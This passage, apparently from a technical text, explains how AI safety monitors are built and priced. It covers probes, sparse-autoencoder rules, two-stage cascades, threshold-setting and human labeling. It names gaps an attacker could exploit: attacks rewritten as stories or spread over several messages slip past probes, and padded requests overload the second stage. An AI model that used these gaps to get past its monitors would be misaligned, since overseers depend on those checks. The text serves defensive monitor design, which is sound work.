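DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-4o-mini on both accuracy and cost, and Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on both. That leaves DeepSeek and Gemini on the Pareto frontier. Gemini cost 21 times as much as DeepSeek and made three fewer errors, a difference that could easily be chance. At these rates, a million logs would cost $1,700 with DeepSeek and $36,200 with Gemini. Yue and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as their default, although DeepSeek was cheaper and more accurate in their own table.

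The accuracy figures make the monitors look better than they are, because most of the failures were probably absent from most logs. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the monitor with one that reported each failure at random 11% of the time. If each failure occurred in about 11% of logs, a monitor that never reported anything would be right about 89% of the time. The table also combines misses and false alarms, so it can't show which model misses the fewest failures.

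A monitor's instructions also affect its cost. AutoRAS uses its monitor's feedback to improve the design of a multi-agent system. A more detailed scheme with 14 kinds of failure cost 4.5 times as much as the paper's own and didn't make the resulting systems more accurate. The cheapest scheme, a single pass over the whole log, cost less than a third as much, but the resulting systems' accuracy under attack fell from 82.35% to 75.16%.

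### Putting a price on each feature

A team with a list of candidate features can write its choice as a minimisation problem. For a set of features S, it minimises

error(S) + λ · cost(S)

The parameter λ is the amount of error that the team would accept to save one unit of cost. If λ is 0.2 percentage points per millisecond, a feature that takes 10 ms is worth including only if it reduces error by more than 2 percentage points. The error can be a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, like that of Kramár and colleagues, with weights that reflect how bad each is.

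Some teams have a fixed limit instead. A car's computer may have 11 ms available for monitoring, with no benefit if the monitor finishes sooner. The team then looks for the feature set with the lowest error among those that fit the limit.

Penalised regression solves an approximate version of the priced problem while it trains the monitor. It minimises

loss(w) + λ · Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|

where cⱼ is the cost of feature j and wⱼ is its weight. The penalty rises at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the loss faster than λcⱼ. With λ at 0.1 (in units of loss here), a feature that costs 1 ms has to reduce the loss by more than 0.1 per unit of weight. A feature that costs 10 ms has to reduce it by more than 1. Features whose weights stay at zero drop out, and the deployed system never has to compute them.

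The penalty grows with the size of a feature's weight, although the time needed to compute the feature does not depend on its weight. It therefore shrinks the weights of useful features too. Engineers can correct this by using the penalty only to choose the features, then retraining on those features without it. They also need to put all the features on the same scale first, because otherwise the penalty on a feature would depend on whether it was measured in metres or kilometres.

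### Greedy selection and where it goes wrong

Greedy selection adds one feature at a time, each time picking the one with the largest gain per unit of cost, given the features already chosen. It stops when no remaining feature fits the budget. This method is fast and often good enough, but an early low-cost choice can rule out a better combination.

Suppose a monitor has a budget of 11 ms and three candidate features. The gain of a set of features is the number of points by which it reduces the error.

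| Features | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ms | 6 |
| C | 1 ms | 5 |
| B | 10 ms | 7 |
| A and C | 2 ms | 7 |
| B and C | 11 ms | 9 |
| A and B | 11 ms | 10 |

Greedy selection picks A first because it gains 6 points per millisecond, against 5 for C and 0.7 for B. C detects mostly the same cases as A, so it now adds only 1 point, but it takes only 1 ms. B would add 4 points in 10 ms, or 0.4 per millisecond, so the procedure picks C. The remaining 9 ms is too little time to add B, so the procedure ends with 7 points when A and B would have given 10.

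A and B gain 3 points more than A and C but take 9 ms longer. Choosing A and C is therefore a mistake unless other software could put those 9 ms to a use worth more than 3 points, or a third of a point per millisecond.

With ten features, a team can train a monitor on every set within the budget, since there are only 1,024 possible sets, but 30 features give more than a billion. A practical compromise is to run greedy selection and then try replacing each chosen feature with an unchosen one. In the example, replacing C with B gives the best set in one step.

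All of these methods rely on measured gains, and small gains are hard to measure. On 500 test cases, the one-point gain from adding C after A is only five cases. When a search tries thousands of features, some will show a gain that large by luck, so the team needs a separate set of cases to check the final choice.

### Features that share a computation

The listed times can also be wrong when features share computation. Suppose B and D are two outputs of the same small language model, which takes 9.9 ms to run, and reading each output takes another 0.1 ms. Listing 10 ms for each feature gives a total of 20 ms, far over the budget, but together they take only 10.1 ms. Listing 0.1 ms for each makes the opposite error, because it leaves out the model run. If the monitor already uses both, dropping D saves only 0.1 ms, because B still needs the model run.

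Engineers should budget for features that share a processing step as a group, counting the shared step once and adding a small amount for each output. In penalised regression, a group penalty does roughly this by pushing all the weights in a group to zero together.

Activations are the most important shared computation for language models. If the system has to run an extra pass to get them, the first probe on a model like those in *The Agent Knew* takes 32 to 97 ms, and a second probe on the same pass adds microseconds. The time a probe adds therefore depends on what else the team runs.

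### Two features out of 1,100

Engineers faced the same choice long before language models. *Monitorology* (Malek, 2019) summarises a 2006 study by Malek and G. A. Hoffmann on predicting failures in telephone servers. They started with more than 1,100 measured quantities and used regression methods and over 110 million experiments to look for the most informative ones.

The final predictor used two features, the number of exceptions per second (errors the software raises while it runs) and how fast the operating system's memory use was growing. It had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of over 0.8. Malek reports that the choice of features affected precision and recall more than the choice of model did.

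The search that produced this saving took a lot of computation. Testing every pair of 1,100 features takes about 600,000 runs, and testing every set of five would take 13 trillion, which is too many to try them all. The small monitor also misses up to a fifth of failures, including any that leave both errors and memory growth normal, and its alarms don't identify the cause.

A team can also reduce a monitor's overhead by measuring a feature less often. In a later study of malware detection, Malek and his co-authors took measurements at intervals from 2 to 16 seconds. Going from 2 to 16 seconds cuts the number of measurements to an eighth, and the longer intervals made detection only slightly worse as long as they adjusted the alarm threshold. Malek suggests measuring more often when the system seems to be in danger.

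### Adding interactions only when a case is unclear

A monitor can also vary how much compute it uses from case to case. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a truncated polynomial classifier that does this. It starts as a linear probe and adds further terms only when the score is uncertain.

The extra terms represent interactions between two or more numbers in the activation. Suppose one number tracks chemistry and another tracks requests for instructions, and only the combination is a concern. A linear probe has to weight each number separately, so its score rises somewhat for a chemistry lesson or a recipe. A term that multiplies the two numbers is large only when both numbers are large.

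An activation z of length D has D² products of two numbers, which is 67 million for a width of 8,192. The researchers therefore describe each order of interaction with a limited number R of learned directions u:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

The first sum runs over the orders k, from 2 up to the highest, and the second over the R directions. λₖᵣ is a learned weight, unrelated to the price above. With 64 directions, the second-order term needs about 524,000 weights instead of 67 million.

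Training starts with the linear probe and adds one order at a time. Each new term is trained to correct the score while the earlier terms stay fixed, so the classifier works at every stopping point, and a team can add stronger terms later without changing the weaker ones. An operator can use a fixed number of terms for all traffic or have the monitor stop as soon as the probability falls outside a middle band. If the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a linear score of +3 gives a probability of 0.95 and ends the calculation, but a score of +0.5 gives 0.62 and triggers the next term.

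Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, for four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. On some models and categories of harm, using a fixed number of terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe and up to 6% over small neural networks of the same size. Stopping early performed about as well as using the full polynomial, with only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

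The method is less safe when the linear probe is confidently wrong. If the probe gives a disguised attack a probability of 0.02, the calculation stops, and the terms that might have caught the attack are never computed. The probes also average the activations over the whole prompt, so they have the same weakness on long texts as other probes that use the mean, and adding terms can't recover information lost in the averaging.

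Early stopping saves little computation in absolute terms. Evaluating four extra orders with 64 directions each would take about 4 million operations per prompt on a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, which uses 140 billion operations for a single token. One monitor running beside a large model could evaluate every term on every prompt without noticeably increasing the total computation. Early stopping is more useful when hundreds of monitors share a server.

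### GateWatch: four readable features per probe

Spanioli and David designed GateWatch for that situation. It takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation using a few of many thousands of features. People can often describe what an SAE feature responds to, such as promotional offers or forms of address.

A monitor that computes all of an SAE's features needs a lot of processing and memory. An SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B needs about 59 million multiplications per token and 113 MiB of memory. Running one at each of the 42 layers would increase the model's computation by more than a quarter. But each feature has its own row of weights, so a monitor that uses four features can compute only those four.

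GateWatch first turns each feature into three yes-or-no values: whether it is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Over 42 layers, this gives about two million candidates. It ranks them by how differently they behave in the two classes:

r = |P(active | positive) − P(active | negative)|

It keeps the highest-ranked candidates and searches for a short logical rule that combines them. A made-up rule for spam is "an offer appears anywhere, and the text doesn't end with a name". Three search methods propose rules of at most five or ten logic gates, and it selects the rule with the highest accuracy on validation data. The table gives average results over 24 text classification tasks for one of these search methods, with at most five gates.

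| Probe | What it reads | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% | 987 KiB |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% | 115,261 KiB |
| GateWatch, 3.8 features on average | All layers and tokens | 80.49% | 26 KiB |

GateWatch scores 1.17 points lower than the full SAE probe and uses about 4,400 times less memory. This comparison overstates the saving, because the full SAE probe also leaves most of its features unused. It used 265 on average, and storing only those would take about 1.8 MiB, 71 times as much as GateWatch. Plain logistic regression on raw activations, which needs no SAE, takes 113 KiB.

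The accuracy gap is smaller than it would be in an equal comparison, because GateWatch reads 42 layers and every token, while the other probes read one layer at one token. When GateWatch was also limited to one layer and one token, its accuracy was 74.02%, 7.64 points below the full SAE probe. Reading more layers and tokens made up for most of the accuracy it lost by using so few features. Spanioli and David didn't test how accurate a conventional probe would be if it could choose a few features from all layers and tokens.

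Using a logical rule did not reduce GateWatch's accuracy. When logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network used the features GateWatch had selected, accuracy stayed between 80.39% and 80.61%. As with the telephone servers, the features limited accuracy. GateWatch beat the full SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spam and sentiment. On 11 tasks that depend on relations between statements, such as whether one sentence follows from another, it was 5.58 points worse.

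Like any method that scores features one by one, the ranking can discard features that are useful only in combination. Suppose a text is positive exactly when one of two features is active but not both, and each feature is active in half of the positive texts and half of the negative texts. Both features then have r = 0, so the ranking discards them, although together they identify every positive text. The ranking can also keep two features that detect the same thing, like A and C in the budget example.

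In the test with 1,000 probes, GateWatch kept 97% to 98% of the server's throughput and 99.8% of its cache capacity, and used less than 1 KiB of memory per request. It computes each SAE feature once and shares it among all the probes that use it. Logistic regression with a similar streaming method kept 95% to 96% of throughput but needed ten times as much memory for its weights. Some of the 1,000 probes were synthetic, so this test measured throughput and memory use, not accuracy.

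A team that adopts GateWatch needs an SAE for every layer it reads, and new ones whenever the monitored model changes. Software writes the feature descriptions, which are sometimes vague or wrong, so a rule can look clearer than it is. GateWatch outputs only yes or no, so an operator who wants fewer false positives has to build a new rule. None of the 24 tasks involved monitoring a live agent, and an accuracy of around 80% would produce far too many false positives where harm is rare.

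## Combining a cheap monitor with an expensive one

A monitor that raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking can still select cases for a better monitor to check. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores every case. Cases below its threshold pass without another check, and the rest go to an expensive second stage, which either flags them or lets them pass.

### What a cascade costs

With c₁ and c₂ for the cost of running each stage on one case, and e for the share of cases that the first stage escalates, the expected cost per case is

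cost = c₁ + e · c₂

The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system whose first stage was a language model about a third the size and cost of the second. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per case, the system costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as the paper also reports. Escalating fewer cases would save little, because the system would cost 0.333 even if it escalated nothing. A cheaper first stage saves much more. With a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the system would cost about 0.055, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433. Anthropic built such a system and reports a reduction of about 8 times.

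The formula fits another of the paper's figures less well. It predicts that the two-stage system uses 2.3 times less compute than its second stage alone. The paper reports that the full system uses 5.4 times less compute than the older exchange classifier. The updated second stage accounts for a factor of 3, so the cascade itself reduced compute by a factor of only about 1.8. Rounding in the inputs may explain part of the gap.

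The two stages cost the same in total when c₂/c₁, the cost of a second-stage call relative to a first-stage call, equals 1/e, where e is the share of inputs escalated. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studied cascades that screen web requests for attacks, a similar problem outside AI monitoring. When the first stage escalated 5% of harmless requests, the second stage cost more in total than the first if each of its examinations cost more than 20 first-stage calls. A language model can cost thousands of times as much as a probe, so almost the whole cost of a cascade that combines them depends on the share escalated.

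### The limit on recall

If the first stage escalates a share r₁ of the harmful cases, and the second stage flags a share r₂ of the harmful cases it receives, the recall of the whole is

R = r₁ · r₂

With 95% and 96%, the cascade catches 91%. It can never catch more than 95%, however good the second stage is.

The second stage can catch only the harmful cases that the first stage escalates. Suppose the second stage would catch 96 of 100 harmful cases if it read them all, and the first stage fails to escalate 5. If the 4 cases that the second stage would miss are among those 5, the cascade catches 95. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, it catches 91. Testing each stage separately can't show which of these results the cascade will get.

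False positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes a cascade useful. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless cases and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade flags 0.1% of harmless cases. Cunningham's team could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test data.

With more than two stages, the losses can add up. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of probes to save computation by stopping agent runs that are going to fail. A probe scores the agent after each of its first six rounds, and a run that would have succeeded has to pass every check. Two checks that each pass 98% of these runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but 96% if they stop different ones. The paper therefore sets the six thresholds together. In a crafting game, with a target of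 keeping 90% of the successful runs, this saved 60.2% of the tokens the agent would have written. The best single check saved 40.1%, and six checks with the same recall target saved 8.3%.

Demonstrating high recall also takes a lot of data. Ruan's team calculates that supporting a claim of 99% recall with 95% confidence requires a separate sample with 299 successful runs, even if the cascade stops none of them. By the same arithmetic, a team would need to test a monitor's first stage on 299 independent attacks, with no misses, to claim 99% recall with the same confidence.

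Even then, the claim covers only attacks like those in the sample. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained and set up the first stage on data that left out one family of web attacks at a time. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder it may use. Over ten training runs, a fine-tuned ModernBERT language model gave 37% to 60% of these requests a probability below 5% of being an attack. It escalated only 50% to 81% of them while escalating at most 5% of harmless requests. When path traversal was in its training data, it escalated nearly all of the same attacks.

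Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer a typed question with a probability, were not trained on the task but did much better, escalating at least 97.6% of every family within the same limit. But the attacks are public, so they may have been in both models' training data. Jev also escalated all nine exploits published after its release, and Clef escalated four of the five published after its own. These results are encouraging, but the test is very small.

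### Trusting the cheap score at both extremes

A cascade can also skip the second stage when the first is confident that a case is harmful. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Harmless |
| Between the thresholds | The language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | Harmful |

Suppose that, of 100 harmful prompts, 60 score above the probe's upper threshold, 35 fall between the two thresholds and 5 score below the lower one. If the language model correctly flags 96% of the harmful prompts it receives, the cascade catches 60 + 0.96 × 35, or about 94. Sending all 95 prompts above the lower threshold to the language model would catch about 91 and cost more. The drawback of the cascade is that the language model doesn't recheck prompts above the upper threshold, so if 0.2% of harmless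 prompts score that high, the false positive rate is at least 0.2%.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a rule that defers every prompt to the language model. They then return prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, labeling the lowest-scoring ones "harmless" and the highest-scoring ones "harmful". Each returned prompt saves one call to the language model and changes the error. The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so software can repeatedly pick whichever end adds less error per call saved. An operator can also mix two rules. If a random half of the traffic goes through a rule that defers 4% of prompts and the other half through one that defers 12%, the average deferral rate is 8%, and the expected error is midway between the errors of the two rules.

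The probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so relying on the probe for some prompts can produce fewer errors than deferring every prompt to the language model.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, Kramár's team found that deferring about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and that deferring more than the best amount raised the error again. The cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Running Flash on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so either the deferred prompts were much shorter than average or the lower cost comes from a setting that defers fewer of them.

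The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also drew their curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the lowest point probably looks better than it would on new prompts. They consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter. The cost saving is much larger than these uncertainties.

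Flash gave better results as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers left Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost.

### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's final design uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score all traffic as the model writes. When the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

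final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after escalation. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is +0.85, and the system refuses the request at a threshold of 0. A cascade that used only the classifier's score would allow it. Unlike DeepMind's rule, this design sends even the requests with the highest probe scores to the classifier.

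Cunningham and colleagues compared it with their three other designs:

| Design | Relative compute | Serious failures per 100,000 test queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

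The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% reported in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper from 2025. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design already refused only 0.073% of requests, so the probe and the cascade can explain little of the drop. The final system refused about 140 more requests per million than the two language-model stages did.

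One possible reason is that the probe flags harmless scientific questions more often. The traffic may also have differed, since the 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment rather than a first week in production. In shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

The final system's lower failure rate is weak evidence that it is more robust, because it had one failure in about 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the two language-model stages. If both systems had the same true failure rate, the final system would have at most one of the six failures about half the time. No tester found a strategy that worked on all eight forbidden questions against either system during the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme later found such strategies against the two language-model stages, using automated tools and substantial effort.

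### Why different features help

Combining two monitors improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's raw score is the correct value plus random noise with variance s², and the correlation between the two noises is ρ. The noise in their average then has variance

s² · (1 + ρ) / 2

If two monitors' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes only 5% of that variance, compared with 35% at a correlation of 0.3. Two language models that read the same text and learn from the same examples are likely to misjudge the same cases. A probe reads activations instead, so its errors may be less correlated with theirs.

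Cunningham's team tested this on the attack attempts it had used to evaluate its probe. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the monitors' scores, which is 1 when two monitors rank the attempts in the same order. The Haiku-based classifier correlated less with the probe than with a smaller classifier. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two classifiers brought only a modest gain.

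The low correlation alone is weak evidence, because a monitor that returned random numbers would have an even lower one and add nothing. The improvement from averaging is stronger evidence, but it is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the weight for each pair that let through the fewest attacks in the test set. This bias is probably small for the probe and classifier, since equal weights, which need no tuning, did almost as well.

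The results from Kramár and colleagues show where such differences can come from. Their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different weaknesses:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Short harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

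A second monitor can help even when it is less accurate than the first. McKenzie and colleagues averaged their probe's score with a language model's on the cases where the probe was least certain. This did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was a fine-tuned Gemma with 1 billion parameters, which was less accurate than the probe. Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model, was the only one whose best performance didn't improve when the probe was added. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as sending it all of them.

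McKenzie's team treated the cases closest to the probe's median score as the least certain. This suited test sets in which half the cases were high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the two classes. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the median case is ordinary, and the rule would send almost only ordinary cases to the language model. A team with such traffic would have to select cases around a much higher score.

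### When a cascade does not pay

If the first stage is weak, a high threshold makes it miss harmful cases, which then never reach the second stage, while a low threshold makes it escalate so many cases that the saving from using two stages disappears.

The first monitor can also escalate a much larger share of traffic in use than the team planned. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set the thresholds of four probes to flag 5% of safe responses in one dataset. On the test data, the probes flagged 10.4% to 19% of safe responses. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the second stage would cost two to four times its budget. Two text monitors set up the same way flagged only 5.6% and 6.2%, but cost far more to run.

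Attackers can deliberately increase the share of requests escalated to the second stage. When Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless web requests with meaningless parameters, Clef escalated 97% of them. An attacker who sends enough of these requests can overload the second stage without sending an attack that the operator could recognise and block.

A cascade also saves little when many cases are hard. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev compares pairs of answers and passes the pairs it is unsure about to GPT-6. These are the results on a set of pairs that test correctness, where Jev alone was 10 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6:

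| Pairs escalated | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 | Fee (GPT-6 alone = 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.00 points | 0.01 | 0.18 s |
| 12% | −7.75 points | 0.14 | 0.45 s |
| 40% | −2.25 points | 0.42 | 1.10 s |
| 58% | −0.25 points | 0.60 | 1.49 s |
| 100% | 0 points | 1.01 | 2.37 s |

Jev costs about a hundredth as much as GPT-6, but combining the two to nearly match GPT-6's accuracy still cost 60% as much as using GPT-6 alone. Almost all of that cost came from the pairs escalated to GPT-6, so a cheaper first stage can't save much.

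The kind of traffic can have the same effect. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI screens its GPT-5 thinking models for biological misuse with a fast classifier that detects the topic, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether to show the reply. A topic filter sends only a small part of a general chatbot's traffic to the second model, but it would send nearly all the traffic from a service for biologists.

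The average delay also understates the wait for escalated cases, which go through both stages. If a probe escalated 5% of an agent's actions to the 33-second reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew*, the average delay would be under 2 seconds, but each escalated action would wait 33 seconds. That may be acceptable before a bank transfer but not in a moving car. If the last stage is a human reviewer, the wait is usually even longer.

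*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) describes a way to choose when to call a language model if the time for checking each text is limited. Several small detectors vote on whether a text contains planted instructions (a prompt injection). If the vote is close, the system consults the language model, but only when a separate predictor estimates that the model will judge this text correctly. Otherwise, it uses the detectors' vote. If the predictor is accurate, this avoids some calls that would add delay without improving the decision. The operator can set the escalation threshold from predicted delays without labeled examples, but needs labeled attacks to measure how many the system misses at that threshold.

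## Where human judgement enters the design

Every monitor in a cascade learns from labeled cases, and its measured error rates are only as reliable as those labels. People decide what counts as harmful, write down the definition, label examples, correct the monitor once it is running and review its flags. They also choose the monitor's input variables when its features are designed.

### Writing down what counts as harmful

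Anthropic defines harm in a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The examples in *Constitutional Classifiers* concern chemical weapons. The harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

Without the harmless list, the classifier refuses too many legitimate requests, much as the probe in the earlier chemistry example flagged a student's homework.

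Language models then turn the constitution into training data:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise carry the label "harmful".
4. Software adds translations, paraphrases and versions disguised with known attack techniques.

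The labels come from the categories, so nobody has to label each example. When a new threat appears, the team edits the constitution and generates new data. But a vague rule can put the same mistake into thousands of examples.

A definition of harm also needs a cutoff for how detailed an answer must be to count as harmful. In an early test, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the cutoff was raised to about the same detail, nobody got more than six. Chemists and security specialists have to judge whether a half-detailed answer is dangerous, because the training data can't be used to decide that.

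People also decide how bad each kind of error is. In the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimised, flagging 1% of ordinary requests counts as much as flagging 25% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would probably choose different weights.

### Soft labels from a larger classifier

A hard label is either 0 or 1, while a soft label can be any number in between, such as 0.7 for an exchange that is probably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with soft labels in place of the hard labels from the constitution. The soft labels came from a large classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same model.

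With a soft label q, the cross-entropy for a score of p is

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the probe's score, p, equals the large classifier's score, q. If q is 0.7, a p of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and a p of 0.99 gives 1.39. The probe therefore learns to give intermediate scores to the cases where the large classifier does.

The probe also copies the large classifier's mistakes. Human judgement passes from the constitution to the synthetic examples, then to the large classifier and finally to the probe, and each step can distort it. In Anthropic's case the extra step made little difference, since hard labels led to similar performance.

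### What security experts labeled for DeepMind

Kramár's team at Google DeepMind relied more directly on experts. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labeled short attack prompts and harmless requests that resemble them. For example, they labeled as harmless a question about how the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency, exploited a software flaw. They labeled as an attack a question about how to execute an SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database. A student might ask either question, so the labels depend on the experts' view of what an answer would enable someone to do.

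Experts' time limits how many such examples a team can have. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks spread over several messages, and all 41 were synthetic. This may be one reason the selected probe missed about a quarter of such attacks in testing.

Automatic changes to an expert's example can make its label wrong. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, it could remove the harmful request, so the researchers had a model check whether the response to each rewritten prompt was harmful.

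There is little evidence on how often experts disagree about cases like these. A team can measure the disagreement by having two experts label the same cases independently. Discarding ambiguous cases, as McKenzie's team did, makes the labels more consistent but removes the cases experts are most likely to disagree on.

### What wrong labels do

The effect of wrong labels on training depends on whether they are random. Suppose 10% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless cases are mislabelled at random. The scores that minimise the cross-entropy are then 0.9 for harmful cases and 0.1 for harmless ones. The monitor still ranks the cases correctly, but a threshold of 0.95 would flag nothing.

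Systematic labeling errors are worse. If the experts label every question about scanning a network as an attack, the monitor learns to flag all of them, and more examples labeled the same way won't correct this. If the same experts also label the test set, these false alarms count as correct flags.

Wrong labels can also make a good monitor look bad. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labeling errors account for some of the poor results on their jailbreak test. That test applies a list of known disguises to each attack prompt, so one mislabeled prompt produces many mislabeled test cases.

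In a small test set, a few labels can noticeably change the measured error rate. Nearly all the error rates the team reports for short harmless security questions are multiples of 1/149, so the set probably contained 149 questions, of which the selected probe flagged 10. If three of those 10 were really attacks, the false positive rate would be 4.8% instead of 6.7%.

When harm is rare, even very accurate labelers can make a monitor's recall look far lower than it is. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor flags exactly those 100. If labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless exchanges as harmful, the data contain about 1,000 false "harmful" labels, and the monitor appears to have a recall of 9%. Having a second person check the 1,100 exchanges labeled harmful would remove nearly all of these errors, provided the two people don't make the same mistakes.

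### Correcting a monitor while it runs

Labels can also come from people who correct a monitor in use. An early example is the system of Lukina and colleagues, which monitors an image classifier for kinds of objects it wasn't trained on.

The monitor first groups the training images of each class by their activations at one layer. For each group it stores a centre c and, for every dimension i, a radius r. The distance of a new image with activation p from a group is

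d = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

A distance above 1 means that the activation lies outside the group's range in at least one dimension. The system then works as follows.

1. The classifier predicts a class, and the monitor computes the distance to the nearest group of that class.
2. If the distance exceeds the class's threshold, initially 1, the monitor flags the image and a person gives the correct label.
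3. If the classifier was right, the flag was a false alarm. Once the monitor's precision falls below the target of 0.9, the system updates the group centres and raises the threshold.
4. If the classifier was wrong, the system saves the labeled image. It retrains a copy of the classifier once it has enough images of a new class, or once the copy's precision falls too low, and then rebuilds the monitor.

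The new threshold in step 3 is

new threshold = old threshold + (d − old threshold) · s* / s

where s is the number of labeled examples of the class and s* is the number considered enough to learn one. If the old threshold is 1, the falsely flagged image has a distance of 1.4, s* is 300 and s is 600, the threshold rises to 1.2. The more examples the system has, the less a single false alarm changes the threshold.

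The researchers tested the system on five collections of images, starting with a classifier that knew about half of the classes.

| Images | Questions allowed | Average precision of flags | Accuracy of adapted classifier | Accuracy if trained on all classes at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 0.81 | 97% | 99% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | 0.74 | 79% | 91% |
| Animals and vehicles | 2,500 | 0.75 | 54% | 79% |
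| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 0.67 | 87% | 88% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 11,280 | 0.81 | 71% | 86% |

The monitor's average precision never reached 0.9, but it was higher than that of three simpler monitors on every collection except the traffic signs, where flagging images by the classifier's own confidence reached 0.75. About half of the images initially belonged to unknown classes, which made high precision easier to reach. Where harm is rare, the same error rates would give far lower precision.

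Adjusting the monitor is much faster than retraining. For the animals and vehicles, an adjustment took about 40 seconds on a laptop processor, while retraining the classifier and rebuilding the monitor took about 46 minutes. The experiments assume a person who answers at once and is always right. Lukina's team points out that some fields, such as medical imaging, may have no such person.

### Interventions as labels

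People supervising a robot take over when something looks wrong, and these takeovers provide labels without a separate annotation step. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, used them to train a monitor for a robot arm.

In the first round, a person watched the robot continuously and intervened when needed. The researchers labeled the states just before each intervention as failures. The classifier therefore learned from situations a person judged risky, so the robot didn't have to drop or break anything to supply examples.

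From the second round on, the monitor determined when to alert the person. It simulated 200 possible futures, each ten steps ahead, and checked whether they led to unfamiliar or failure-like states. It alerted the person to a likely failure only if several recent states had looked bad, which reduced false alarms. The person then watched and could intervene, and each intervention added labels for the next round.

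The table compares the third round with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when several copies of the robot's controller disagree or a learned risk estimate is high. The researchers kept the number of interventions the same for both methods. Overlap is the number of time steps that both the monitor and a person marked as failures, divided by the number that either marked.

| Task | Success, Liu and colleagues | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, Liu and colleagues | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
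|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

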